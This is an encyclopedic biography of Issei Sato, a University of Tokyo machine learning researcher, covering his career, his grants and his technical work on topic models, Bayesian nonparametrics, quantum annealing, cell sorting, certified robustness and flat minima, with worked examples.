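# Issei Sato, machine learning professor at the University of Tokyo

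## Education, posts and collaborators

Issei Sato (佐藤一誠) is a computer scientist and professor at the University of Tokyo. He works on machine learning, in which programs derive rules from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. He has held all his academic posts there, working first on statistical models of text, then on medical images and neural networks, and more recently on the theory behind language models. He runs the university's Machine Learning Laboratory, whose news page, *Issei Sato*, lists new conference papers up to September 2026.

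### Doctorate and posts

Sato did his doctorate in mathematical informatics under Hiroshi Nakagawa between April 2008 and March 2011. Throughout, he held a DC1 fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public funding body that supports selected students from the first year of their doctorate. His degree is Doctor of Information Science and Technology, according to *Issei Sato*, his biography for SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference where he helped teach a course in 2021. The dates below come from Sato's own page, *Issei Sato*.

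| Dates | Position | Part of the University of Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 – March 2011 | Doctoral student and research fellow | Mathematical Informatics, Graduate School of Information Science and Technology |
| April 2011 – August 2015 | Assistant professor | Information Technology Center |
| September 2015 – March 2020 | Lecturer | Department of Complexity Science and Engineering, Graduate School of Frontier Sciences |
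| April 2020 – March 2023 | Associate professor | Department of Computer Science, Graduate School of Information Science and Technology |
| April 2023 – present | Professor | Department of Computer Science, Graduate School of Information Science and Technology |

The English titles of four Japanese academic ranks can mislead. An assistant professor (*jokyō*, 助教) holds the lowest of the four, normally within a senior colleague's laboratory. A lecturer (*kōshi*, 講師) ranks one step higher, whereas a British lecturer is near the start of an academic career. An associate professor (*junkyōju*, 准教授) ranks just below a full professor and often leads projects independently, and a professor (*kyōju*, 教授) usually heads a laboratory. Some academics skip a rank, as Masashi Sugiyama, later Sato's collaborator, did. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he became an assistant professor in 2001, an associate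 professor in 2003 and a full professor in 2014, without having been a lecturer.

Sato's moves between departments were also less clear-cut than the table suggests. He held affiliated posts in computer science and information science as a lecturer, and has kept one in complexity science since 2020. *Satou Issei*, his entry in the National Institute of Informatics grants database, dates his promotion to professor a year early. The database takes researchers' posts from project records.

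### Nakagawa and Sugiyama

Nakagawa worked on text mining, the automatic extraction of information from large bodies of text, and on ways of analysing personal data without exposing the people in it. He and Sato were working together before Sato began his doctorate. Their 2007 paper, *階層ベイズモデルによる多重トピック文書の確率的生成モデルの構築*, proposed a statistical model for documents that belong to several topics at once. Nakagawa's listed affiliation on the paper was the Information Technology Center, where Sato took his first post four years later.

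Sato also joined three of Nakagawa's grants. One, from 2009 to 2012, dealt with "long tail" data, in which a few items appear very often and many appear rarely. The other two, between 2012 and 2015, concerned privacy. NII credits the pair with 29 joint outputs under these projects, on subjects including how to distinguish people who share a name on the web and how to mine data held by several parties who do not want to reveal it to one another. Sato continued to work on long-tail data well after his doctorate.

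Sugiyama came from outside this circle. He took his doctorate at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2001 and taught there until October 2014, when he became professor in the Department of Complexity Science and Engineering at the University of Tokyo, eleven months before Sato arrived as a lecturer. Since July 2016 he has also directed the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a national AI research centre where Sato led a team. Sato and Sugiyama began writing papers together while Sato was a lecturer and continued after Sato changed departments. Their many joint papers cover robustness, flat minima and other questions about neural networks.

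### Training, priors, posteriors and generalisation

A model, in this field, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. To train the model, an algorithm changes the parameters until the formula fits a set of example data. Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the parameters. Bayesian statistics, the tradition in which Sato started, keeps a probability for every possible setting instead. The prior is the distribution of those probabilities before the data come in, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

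p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

Here θ stands for the parameters, p(θ) is the prior, p(θ | data) is the posterior, and p(data | θ) is the probability of seeing these data if θ were the true setting. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is unknown and the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If ten tosses give seven heads, the posterior peaks at 0.7 and has an average of 8/12, or about 0.67. A prior that favoured fair coins would pull both figures towards one half. The denominator, p(data), adds up the contributions of all possible settings. Calculating it exactly is easy for a coin but usually infeasible for a model with many thousands of unknowns, and in much of his early work Sato looked for good substitutes.

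Many of those unknowns are latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes but that would explain the data, such as the topic behind each word in a document. In the 2007 paper, for example, Sato and Nakagawa changed an earlier model that assumed all the topics of a document contribute to it equally. They let the shares vary and put a prior over them, and they found their version effective in a test on sorting documents into several topics at once.

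Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data it wasn't trained on. A model can reproduce its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones.

### From latent variables to medical images

The grants Sato led from 2012 onwards show how his interests changed, though less abruptly than their titles suggest. The first, a grant for young scientists, ran from April 2012 to March 2014 and provided ¥4.42 million for work on latent variable models. According to its summary in KAKEN, the NII grants database, these models are hard to train because the search has many local optima, settings that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Sato worked on two algorithms to address this. One was deterministic and used collapsed variational Bayes, a kind of variational inference, which approximates a posterior that nobody can compute exactly by finding the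 closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The other used quantum annealing, an optimisation method from physics. He tested both on academic documents and network data.

Collapsed variational Bayes had recently caught up with algorithms that rely on random sampling, which had a reputation for generalising better. But it needed a very large amount of memory and could not, in principle, run in parallel on many processors. Sato (2014) set out to remove both limits on scale in *確率的潜在変数モデルの大規模学習アルゴリズム開発*, a report on a project at the university computing centres.

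The Japan Science and Technology Agency then funded a larger project, from October 2014 to March 2017. Sato called its aim "data-driven intelligence", meaning a kind of intelligence peculiar to computers and data rather than an imitation of human intelligence. In practice, the project's unifying problem was how to learn about rare things from large collections in which almost everything is common. Sato's final report, *統計的潜在意味解析によるデータ駆動インテリジェンスの創発*, describes three pieces of work.

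The first was a faster way to train topic models without throwing away rare words. It used about 20% of the training data to match the predictive performance of the best existing algorithm.

The second study used browsing records from Rikunabi 2015, a Japanese recruitment site for students. Many students looked at only a few companies early in their search. A standard recommendation system would make this worse, because it learns most accurately about the most visited companies. Sato and his colleagues corrected for popularity during training, added background information about students and companies, and used browsing alone to predict where students would later apply. They reported roughly twice the accuracy of earlier methods.

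The third involved work with hospitals. Radiologists at the University of Tokyo Hospital had 10 to 30 minutes for an examination that could produce 300 to 500 images, most showing no lesion. Sato's group was working with the hospital on software that flags suspected brain aneurysms (weak spots in a blood vessel wall) for doctors to check. Doctors could mark lesions during their normal work, and each mark became new training data.

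The software would be harder to use at a second hospital, which would have few marked examples of its own and scanners that produced somewhat different images. Privacy rules would also make it difficult to borrow patient data. The usual remedy, transfer learning, reuses what a system has learned in one setting to help in another, but it can make the second system worse. Sato's method passed on only the trained system's outputs, so no patient data had to move. It also came with a mathematical limit on how far performance could fall, measured by AUC, the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen case with a lesion above one without. Sato wrote that no earlier algorithm offered such a guarantee. The agency's reviewer was more cautious, calling the method promising for places that cannot easily send data elsewhere.

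Sato turned towards neural networks during the same project. The hospital's software relied on image features that experts had designed for aneurysms, and he thought it unrealistic to repeat that effort for every disease. His group therefore trained a convolutional network, a neural network that learns image features itself, and found that it outperformed the existing system, although the report does not give the margin. He also published his two textbooks during these years, and the Database Society of Japan gave him its Kambayashi encouragement award for 2014.

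### RIKEN and ThinkCyte

Sato led the Medical Image Analysis Team at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, which RIKEN, a large public research institute, opened in April 2016 with a subsidy from the education and science ministry (RIKEN AIP, *RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project*, 2023). His March 2019 poster, *ウェット（細胞）✕ハード（計測）✕ソフト（機械学習）の融合よる超高速細胞分類技術の確立* (2019), carries the team's name. According to RIKEN AIP's *佐藤 一誠*, the team he led worked on diagnostic support from medical images and the analysis of single cells. The laboratory has since closed, but the same source gives neither a start nor an end date.

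In June 2018, Sato and eleven co-authors published Ghost Cytometry in *Science*, a method for identifying and sorting cells without the slow process of taking a picture of each one and running image recognition on it. Cells flow in single file past a single-pixel detector, which records how the light from each cell varies as it passes. A machine learning system recognises the type of cell directly from that signal within 10 microseconds, and the device then pushes the cell into the right channel. According to the University of Tokyo's *Sorting ghosts* (2018), the system identified more than 10,000 cells a second, compared with fewer than ten for a human expert with a microscope. At that speed, identifying the four to eight million white cells in a millilitre of blood would take up to about a quarter of an hour.

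Some members of the research team founded a company, ThinkCyte, to sell the equipment, but the university's announcement does not name them. University of Tokyo's *PEAK Staff Profile* says Sadao Ota, the first author of the *Science* paper, co-founded it in 2016, while *ThinkCyte K.K* (2024), from the Japanese government funding agency NEDO, lists only Waichiro Katsuda. The evidence for Sato is weaker. The Org's *Issei Sato*, an undated entry in a third-party commercial directory of company staff, calls him co-founder and senior scientific advisor. This is consistent with his having co-authored the paper, but the entry does not establish what he did at the company or for how long.

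### Generative models and prediction uncertainty

From April 2017 to March 2021, Sato led a much larger grant, worth ¥25.09 million according to KAKEN's *Learning Algorithm for Advanced Generative Models*. The project continued his earlier subject with new methods. In the final report of the same name, Sato (2021) defined a generative model as a mathematical description of how data come about, and singled out latent variables as the means of capturing the structure behind the data. Neural networks could now serve as that description, and researchers could train them by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters most improves the fit.

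Sato worked with Seiya Tokui on estimating gradients for models with yes-or-no latent variables. When a latent variable is continuous, researchers can write it as a smooth function of the parameters and separate random noise, and the gradient passes through that function. This is called the reparameterisation trick. It doesn't work directly for a yes-or-no variable, because a tiny change in a parameter either leaves the variable unchanged or flips it. Sato wanted to keep such variables because they can represent distinct clusters and because people find the presence or absence of a feature easier to interpret than an amount of it. He and Tokui combined reparameterisation with another technique, local expectation gradients, and showed that reusing the same random numbers across the alternatives minimises the noise in the resulting gradient estimate. They presented the work at the International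 Conference on Machine Learning in 2017.

The second half of the project moved from images to tables, which companies use for most of their records. Scarce data was again a concern. Sato, Takeshi Teshima and Sugiyama assumed that the mechanism linking a table's columns stays the same from one setting to another, even when the data look different. A model can then learn the mechanism where data are plentiful and use it to generate extra examples where data are scarce. Work on the robustness of neural networks developed alongside this, and Sato described it in his report as a related side problem.

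His next grant, from April 2020, funded research on how far one can trust a model's confidence in its own predictions. A doctor would act differently on a diagnosis with 60% confidence than on one with 99%, but these figures are useful only if they match how often the model is right. One of the project's papers, from 2021, dealt with this problem in medical diagnosis; its first author, Takahiro Mimori, was also Sato's co-investigator on the grant. The subject was new among his grant titles but close to his starting point, since a posterior also expresses how uncertain one should be. The KAKEN record, *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists a budget of ¥17.29 million and a planned end in March 2025, and marks the project as "declined" in fiscal 2024. Sato began a grant in a higher category that year, which probably explains why he gave this one up.

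A smaller exploratory grant ran alongside it from 2022 to 2024 and funded work on the mathematical foundations of combining optics with machine learning. "Ghost Cytometry" had already shown that the combination could work in practice.

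## Topic models, Bayesian nonparametrics and the textbooks

Sato's early work on practical ways to approximate the posterior focused on topic models, where the user normally chooses the number of topics, and Bayesian nonparametric models, where the number of components can grow with the data. His two textbooks, both in Japanese, cover the same subjects.

### How LDA generates a document

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a topic model that David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats a document as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and models a procedure that could have produced it.

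Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. *Stochastic Collapsed Variational Bayesian Inference for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Foulds, Boyles and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a baseball topic, in which "pitcher", "bat" and "base" are likely words. Each document has its own mixture of topics, such as 70% baseball and 30% finance. For each position in the document, the procedure draws a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. The mixtures and the topics come from Dirichlet distributions, which are priors over lists of proportions that add up to one.

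Learning runs the other way. Only the words are visible, and an algorithm has to work out which topic lies behind each of them. It can first average over all possible mixtures and topics, a step known as collapsing, so that only the topic of each word remains unknown. If the topics of all the other words were known, the probability that an occurrence of word v in document d came from topic t would be proportional to

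(n_dt + γ_t) × (n_tv + β) / (n_t + Vβ)

Here n_dt is the number of other words in the document with topic t, n_tv is the number of times word v has topic t in the whole collection, n_t is the total number of words with that topic, and V is the vocabulary size. The constants γ_t and β come from the priors and give combinations that have not yet occurred a nonzero probability.

Suppose a document contains the word "bat", and six of its other words belong to a baseball topic and two to a zoology topic. "Bat" makes up 3% of the baseball topic and 6% of the zoology topic. Ignoring the small constants, baseball scores 6 × 0.03 = 0.18 and zoology 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, so this "bat" has a 60% chance of belonging to baseball.

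### Why the cruder approximation predicts better

In practice the topics of the other words are unknown too. One common method, the collapsed Gibbs sampler, draws them at random from the formula, one word at a time, over many rounds. Collapsed variational Bayes (CVB), which Yee Whye Teh and colleagues proposed for LDA in 2007, instead keeps a probability of every topic for every word and adjusts these probabilities until they settle. The counts in the formula are then uncertain. If three words each have a 50% chance of belonging to a topic, the topic's count could be anything from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.5.

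CVB approximates the average logarithm of each count from the count's mean and variance. In 2009 Arthur Asuncion and colleagues left out the variance and put the mean count directly into the formula. Although cruder, their version, CVB0, predicted held-out words at least as well as CVB, the Gibbs sampler and the original variational method for LDA. Sato and Nakagawa tried to explain why in *Rethinking Collapsed Variational Bayes Inference for LDA* (2012).

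They used the α-divergence, a family of measures of how far an approximate distribution q lies from the true distribution p:

D_α[p || q] = ∫ [α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x) − p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α)] dx / (α(1 − α))

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same, and α determines which errors it penalises most. As α tends to 0, the divergence becomes the measure that ordinary variational inference minimises. Low values of α heavily penalise q for giving probability to anything nearly impossible under p. This produces a zero-forcing effect, in which doubtful possibilities get estimates close to zero.

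For a single uncertain count n, minimising the divergence gives the estimate (average of n^α)^(1/α). Take a count that is 1 or 3 with equal chance, and leave out the prior's constant:

| α | Type of average | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | (1 + 3) / 2 | 2 |
| Tends to 0 | Geometric mean | √(1 × 3) | About 1.73 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2 / (1 + 1/3) | 1.5 |

CVB's target is 1.73, and its approximation from the mean and variance is close, at about 1.76. CVB0 uses 2, which is a poor approximation to CVB's target but exactly right for α = 1. On this account, CVB approximates its target more accurately than CVB0 does, but that target is less useful than the α = 1 value.

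The difference is larger for rare topics. If a count is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the prior adds 0.1, the estimate is 1.1 at α = 1 but only about 0.46 as α tends to 0. Many counts in a document are this small, so CVB is liable to drop the document's minor topics.

The topic totals need separate treatment because they are in the denominator, so Sato and Nakagawa applied the divergence to the reciprocal, 1/n_t. If a total is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the estimate of its reciprocal at α = 1 is 2/3, the mean of 1 and 1/3. At α = −1 the estimate is 1/2, which is 1 divided by the mean total of 2. CVB0 also divides by the mean total, so it combines α = 1 for the document-topic and topic-word counts with α = −1 for the reciprocals of the topic totals.

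Some zero-forcing remains in the totals, but it has almost no effect. A topic's total covers the whole collection, so its uncertainty is tiny compared with its size. With 120 topics, the correction from the α = −1 estimate to an approximate α = 1 estimate was at most 3.17 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.03%, across the collections Sato and Nakagawa tested.

Those collections were 1,500 papers from the NIPS machine learning conference and 5,000 documents each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the Enron email archive and a set of internet newsgroups. Their vocabularies ranged from 12,245 to 38,272 words. Sato and Nakagawa trained models with 40, 80 and 120 topics on 80% of the words in each document and tested them on the remaining 20%. They measured perplexity, averaged over five runs from random starting points. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model leaves for each word, so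 lower is better.

CVB0 had lower perplexity than CVB, as did two versions that also used α = 1 for the topic totals, one using 50 random samples and the other a formula. Both performed much like CVB0, which supports the claim that the α = −1 part has little effect. The evidence that zero-forcing causes CVB's higher perplexity is less direct. Sato and Nakagawa did not lower α separately for the document-topic counts and the topic-word counts, which would have shown which counts are responsible.

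They also tested a version of CVB0 that saves memory by storing one set of topic probabilities for each distinct word in a document, rather than one for every occurrence. It performed about as well as the standard version. In his computing-centre project, Sato aimed to make memory use depend on the size of the vocabulary rather than on the total number of words in the collection, which grows much faster.

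At the end of their 2012 paper, Sato and Nakagawa listed two remaining tasks, developing a version for streaming data and analyzing whether the method converges. Foulds and colleagues did both for a modified CVB0. For each word in the collection, their algorithm updates running averages of the counts and then discards the word's topic probabilities. It therefore cannot subtract the word's earlier contribution from the counts, which CVB0 does, but the difference is negligible in a large collection.

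With that change, the update has the same form as an algorithm for maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, the search for the most probable setting of the parameters, except that the prior's constants differ by one. MAP estimation with a β of 1.01, for example, uses the same update as the new algorithm with a β of 0.01. Foulds and colleagues used this link to prove that their algorithm converges. On large collections, it also converged faster than the leading streaming method of the time, and often to a better solution.

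The two interpretations of CVB0 are compatible because they describe nearly the same arithmetic. Sato and Nakagawa explain why averaging the counts directly works better than averaging their logarithms. Foulds and colleagues show that CVB0, which was derived as an approximation to the whole posterior, can also be a search for the posterior's peak if the prior is adjusted. Their result also shows that comparisons between algorithms can be misleading, because the same nominal prior can smooth the counts by different amounts in two methods.

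### Letting the number of clusters grow

LDA requires the user to choose the number of topics. Other models raise the same problem, for instance when a researcher doesn't know how many clusters the data contains. Bayesian nonparametrics puts a prior on the groupings themselves. Daichi Mochihashi (持橋) points out in *最近のベイズ理論の進展と応用 (III) ノンパラメトリックベイズ* that the name is misleading, because these models do have parameters, but no small fixed set of them describes the distribution. He traces the idea to a 1973 paper and says it came into practical use in statistics and machine learning from the late 1990s, once researchers had workable methods of computation.

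The standard illustration is the Chinese restaurant process. Data points are customers entering a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables, and each occupied table is a cluster. When the Nth customer arrives, the probabilities are

p(join table k) = N_k / (c + N − 1)

p(open a new table) = c / (c + N − 1)

where N_k is the number of people already at table k and c is the concentration, a positive number that controls how readily new tables open. Suppose c is 1 and four customers are sitting at two tables, three at one and one at the other. The fifth customer joins the larger table with probability 3/5 and the smaller with probability 1/5, and opens a new table with probability 1/5. If c were 4, the chance of a new table would be 1/2.

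Large tables therefore attract more customers, but a customer can always start a new table. The probability of a seating arrangement depends only on table sizes, not the order of arrival. This lets an algorithm remove any data point and reseat it as if it had arrived last, which makes it practical to search for a good arrangement. In a full clustering model, the probability of joining a table also depends on how well the data point matches the others there.

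The hierarchical Dirichlet process applies this idea to topic models. Documents share a set of topics with no fixed limit on its size, and each document uses some of them. Sato, Kenichi Kurihara and Nakagawa presented a paper on it in Beijing in 2012, according to NII. Arnim Bleier, who built on their method in *Practical Collapsed Stochastic Variational Inference for the HDP* (2013), credits them with a simpler way to estimate how popular each topic is across all the documents.

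The method divides a stick of length one among the topics. The first topic takes a fraction of the stick, the second takes a fraction of what is left, and so on. An earlier variational method had to keep track of the variances of counts to set these fractions. Sato and his co-authors needed only the expected number of documents in which each topic appears at least once. If a document has two words, each with a 50% chance of belonging to a topic, the topic appears in that document with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Adding such figures over all documents gives the topic's expected number of appearances. The fraction for a topic is then

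(1 + its appearances) / (1 + its appearances + γ + the appearances of all later topics)

where γ is again a concentration. With γ equal to 1, a first topic with 59 expected appearances, followed by topics with 39 between them, would take 60/100 of the stick. The computation does need an upper limit on the number of topics, but the limit can be generous, since topics that nothing in the data supports receive very little of the stick.

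Bleier combined this with the streaming approach of Foulds and colleagues, so the algorithm no longer had to store topic probabilities for every word. In a small first test on 2,250 Associated Press articles, his version predicted held-out words better than either method alone.

### Quantum annealing on ordinary processors

For clustering, a user often wants one good answer rather than a full posterior. This means finding the most probable seating arrangement, which is a MAP estimate. A common method is simulated annealing, a random search that accepts many changes for the worse at first and gradually fewer. With a realistic amount of computing time, it can still get stuck in a local optimum.

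Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2013), in *Quantum Annealing for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models with Applications to Network Clustering*, ran several such searches at once and linked them in a ring, so each had two neighbours. When one search reseats a customer, it counts the people at each table who share a table with that customer in the neighbouring searches. Each of these companions multiplies the table's weight by e^f, where f is the strength of the link. With f at 0.5, two companions raise the weight by a factor of about 2.7. The link starts near zero, so the searches explore separately at first, and it strengthens over time, which draws them towards shared groupings.

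The algorithm is called "quantum" because Sato and his co-authors derived it from a quantum version of the clustering problem, in which the system can be in a superposition of many seating arrangements. Calculating this system's probabilities directly would require the exponential of an enormous matrix, so they used the Suzuki–Trotter expansion, an established method from physics, to replace it with a set of ordinary systems that influence one another. These are the linked searches, and they run on an ordinary multi-core processor.

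Two earlier algorithms of this kind, both from 2009 and one of them by Sato and colleagues, could not handle a growing number of clusters because they recorded which of K clusters each data point belonged to, with K fixed in advance. The 2013 paper instead uses a table showing which data points share a cluster. For three points, with the first two in one cluster and the third alone, the rows would be 110, 110 and 001. This works for any number of clusters and avoids having to match cluster 1 in one search with cluster 4 in another. For a network of 7,115 people, the full table would have about 50 million entries, but the algorithm never builds it. Sato and his co-authors needed it only to derive the seating rule.

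They tested the method on three networks, grouping members with similar patterns of links. Netscience connects scientists who have co-written papers, Citeseer connects papers by citation, and Wikivote records votes in elections for Wikipedia administrators. They ran 16 linked searches on 16 processor cores for 30 rounds. They compared this with 16 separate simulated annealing searches from the same starting points, 1,600 separate searches, and a beam search, which builds an arrangement step by step while keeping only the 100 most promising candidates. The table gives the number of clusters in each method's best solution.

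| Network | Members | Quantum annealing | 16 separate searches | 1,600 separate searches | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netscience | 1,589 | 26 | 22 | 65 | 61 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 37 | 35 | 30 | 57 |
| Wikivote | 7,115 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 27 |

Both kinds of annealing found more probable arrangements than beam search on all three networks. Quantum annealing also beat the best of the 1,600 separate searches, but only at some settings of Γ₀, the parameter that controls how quickly the links strengthen. All the searches settle early on a poor solution if the links strengthen too fast, and the method is just simulated annealing if they strengthen too slowly. The best value was about 2 for Netscience and 3.5 for the larger Wikivote, because bigger networks have bigger clusters and so need a weaker link per companion. Sato and colleagues recommended starting with a value of about 5, where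 the searches are practically independent, and then trying lower ones.

Linking the searches added little time when each had its own core. A run took about 15 seconds on Netscience and 79 on Wikivote, compared with 13 and 76 for a single simulated annealing search. Trying several values of Γ₀ adds to this, though far less than running 1,600 searches would. The experiment measured how probable the arrangements were under the model, which is a fair test of a search method. It did not test whether the clusters were more useful to someone studying the networks, and this remains unclear from the Netscience results, which had anywhere from 22 to 65 clusters.

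### The two textbooks

Corona-sha published Sato's first textbook, *トピックモデルによる統計的潜在意味解析* ("Statistical latent semantic analysis based on topic models"), in April 2015 as volume 8 of a natural language processing series supervised by Manabu Okumura. The book has about 250 pages before the references and focuses mainly on LDA. It begins with the history of attempts to extract hidden meaning from the way words occur together, then explains LDA and the algorithms for training it. The fourth chapter covers how to use the topics a model has found to predict numbers or sort documents into categories. The last chapter covers extensions of LDA to topics that tend to appear together and to text in which word order matters.

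The book's series and contents suggest that it is for readers who work with text and want to derive the algorithms as well as run them. At least one company, the Japanese news app company Gunosy, used it this way. In *トピックモデルによる統計的潜在意味解析 3.2.3 ~ 3.2.4*, Yoshifumi Seki, writing as ysekky (2016), took a data mining study group there through the book's derivation of Gibbs sampling for LDA line by line.

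Readers can easily confuse the book with Tomoharu Iwata's *トピックモデル* ("Topic Models"), a shorter introduction of 148 pages that Kodansha published in the same month. Kodansha also published a book by Sato a year later.

Kodansha published Sato's *ノンパラメトリックベイズ* ("Bayesian Nonparametrics"), a 160-page book subtitled "The Mathematics of Point Processes and Statistical Machine Learning", in April 2016. The opening chapters assume little specialist knowledge and cover common probability distributions, Bayesian estimation and clustering with a fixed number of groups. The fifth chapter allows infinitely many groups and introduces the Dirichlet process, the model underlying the Chinese restaurant process. The next two chapters cover applications. The first is about detecting points at which the relationship between variables changes, and the second is about describing data by features that are each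 present or absent, with no limit on the number of features.

The last two chapters are much more abstract. Sato introduces measure theory, the branch of mathematics that makes probability rigorous for infinite sets, and then point processes, which scatter points at random over a space. He starts with the Poisson process, in which the numbers of points in separate regions are independent, and uses it to build the gamma process, which attaches a random positive weight to each point. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities and gives a Dirichlet process. The construction also explains why the process produces clusters. All the probability sits on separate points, so repeated draws can land on the same point, and data points whose draws match belong to the same cluster.

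Readers of the book who want to build a clustering program can stop after the applications. The final chapters seem intended for those who also want to know what kind of mathematical object they have been using.

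## Robustness, flat minima and uncertainty

After turning to neural networks, Sato wrote many of his papers with Sugiyama. The news page of the Issei Sato Machine Learning Lab lists joint work accepted as late as September 2023.

### Certified robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes a neural network misclassify it. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences, but they had tested most of them only against known attacks, and new attacks kept breaking them. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) instead looked for a guaranteed distance around each image within which no attack could change the prediction.

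The guarantee combines the network's Lipschitz constant with its margin. If F(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes for an image x, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x + ε) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖ε‖

for every image x and every change ε. The bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The margin, M, is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.

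To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the margin by lowering the correct class's score, by an amount a, and raising a rival's, by an amount b. Both are parts of the same change in the output, so a² + b² cannot exceed (L‖ε‖)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2 × L‖ε‖. The prediction is safe while this is smaller than M, which gives a guaranteed radius of

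r = M / (√2 × L)

Suppose a network with L = 2 gives a photograph scores of 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for fox. The margin is 3, so the radius is 3 / 2.83, or about 1.06. A change of that length to the photograph can move the vector of scores by a distance of at most 2.12. In the worst case, the cat score falls by 1.5 and the dog score rises by 1.5, so they tie at 5.5.

Finding L exactly is too hard for a large network, but an upper bound is enough. When layers run in sequence, multiplying their constants gives one. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and estimating this during training takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch. For an ordinary network, though, the bound was about 40 times larger than the estimated true constant, so the guaranteed radii were tiny.

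Lipschitz-margin training enlarges the radii by adding √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius the user wants. The correct class then has to outscore the others by more than that amount. Lowering L by dividing all the scores by ten would not enlarge the radii, because the margin would also be divided by ten. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives the same answer to every image.

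Tsuzuku and colleagues first tried a small network on images of 28 by 28 pixels. The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, and the bound on L was now only about 1.4 times too large. A standard attack needed a median change of 0.97 to alter the ordinary network's predictions, so the guarantee typically covered changes large enough to alter them. The method did less well at guaranteeing predictions when every pixel could change by up to a fixed amount. A radius of 1.02 covers changes of only 0.036 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A slower method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong covered changes of 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images on the same network.

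The second test used a 16-layer network and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Tsuzuku and colleagues believed this was the largest network anyone had certified. Its median radius was only 0.029. A modified version reached 0.08, equivalent to changing 400 pixel values by 1/255 each, but its accuracy fell to 86%. The researchers also attacked the unmodified version and three networks trained with other methods. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent under attacks of different sizes.

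| Size of attack | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 0.2 | 86.9 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The attacks were far larger than the guaranteed radii, so these figures show resistance to one attack method, and a stronger method could lower them.

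Researchers still use the formula for the radius, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other measures of distance. The networks have changed more, and designers now usually build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without lengthening it. For years most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters, and they did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built versions with one to two billion parameters. These improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% in the share of ImageNet pictures classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of 1. They don't use attention, the central operation of transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

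*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the best current methods for Euclidean distance. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any network, but it is slow and its guarantee is only probabilistic, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes a single run. Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest values that each unit could take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts it at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. The two assessments probably reflect different measures of distance, since intervals naturally suit limits on individual pixels.

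None of these certificates shows that a prediction is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the guaranteed radius. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

### Flat minima and rescaled weights

Networks also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their parameters. At a flat minimum, training error stays low when the parameters change slightly. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima generalise better. One argument is that their parameters can be specified less precisely, and so in fewer bits, and that models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better.

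A common measure of sharpness is curvature, the second derivative of the training error with respect to each parameter. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that the curvature can change arbitrarily while the network's function stays the same. This happens in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Dividing a unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature but not the output.

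If a network with a single unit computes w₁ × w₂ × x for a positive input x, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². When both weights are 1, the error is zero and the curvature is 2 for each weight. Changing w₁ to 0.1 and w₂ to 10 leaves the function the same but changes the curvatures to 200 and 0.02, which makes their total about 50 times larger.

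Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, traced the problem to an unsuitable prior. They worked from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a limit on error on new data that holds with high probability. The bound considers a network with random noise in its weights. More noise raises the training error, but it also brings the distribution of the weights closer to the prior, which lowers the bound. Earlier measures implicitly used the same amount of noise for every weight. For a weight w with curvature h, noise of variance v costs about

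h × v + w² / v

The cost is lowest when v is |w| / √h, which reduces it to 2|w|√h. In the one-unit network, this minimum is about 2.83 for each weight before and after rescaling.

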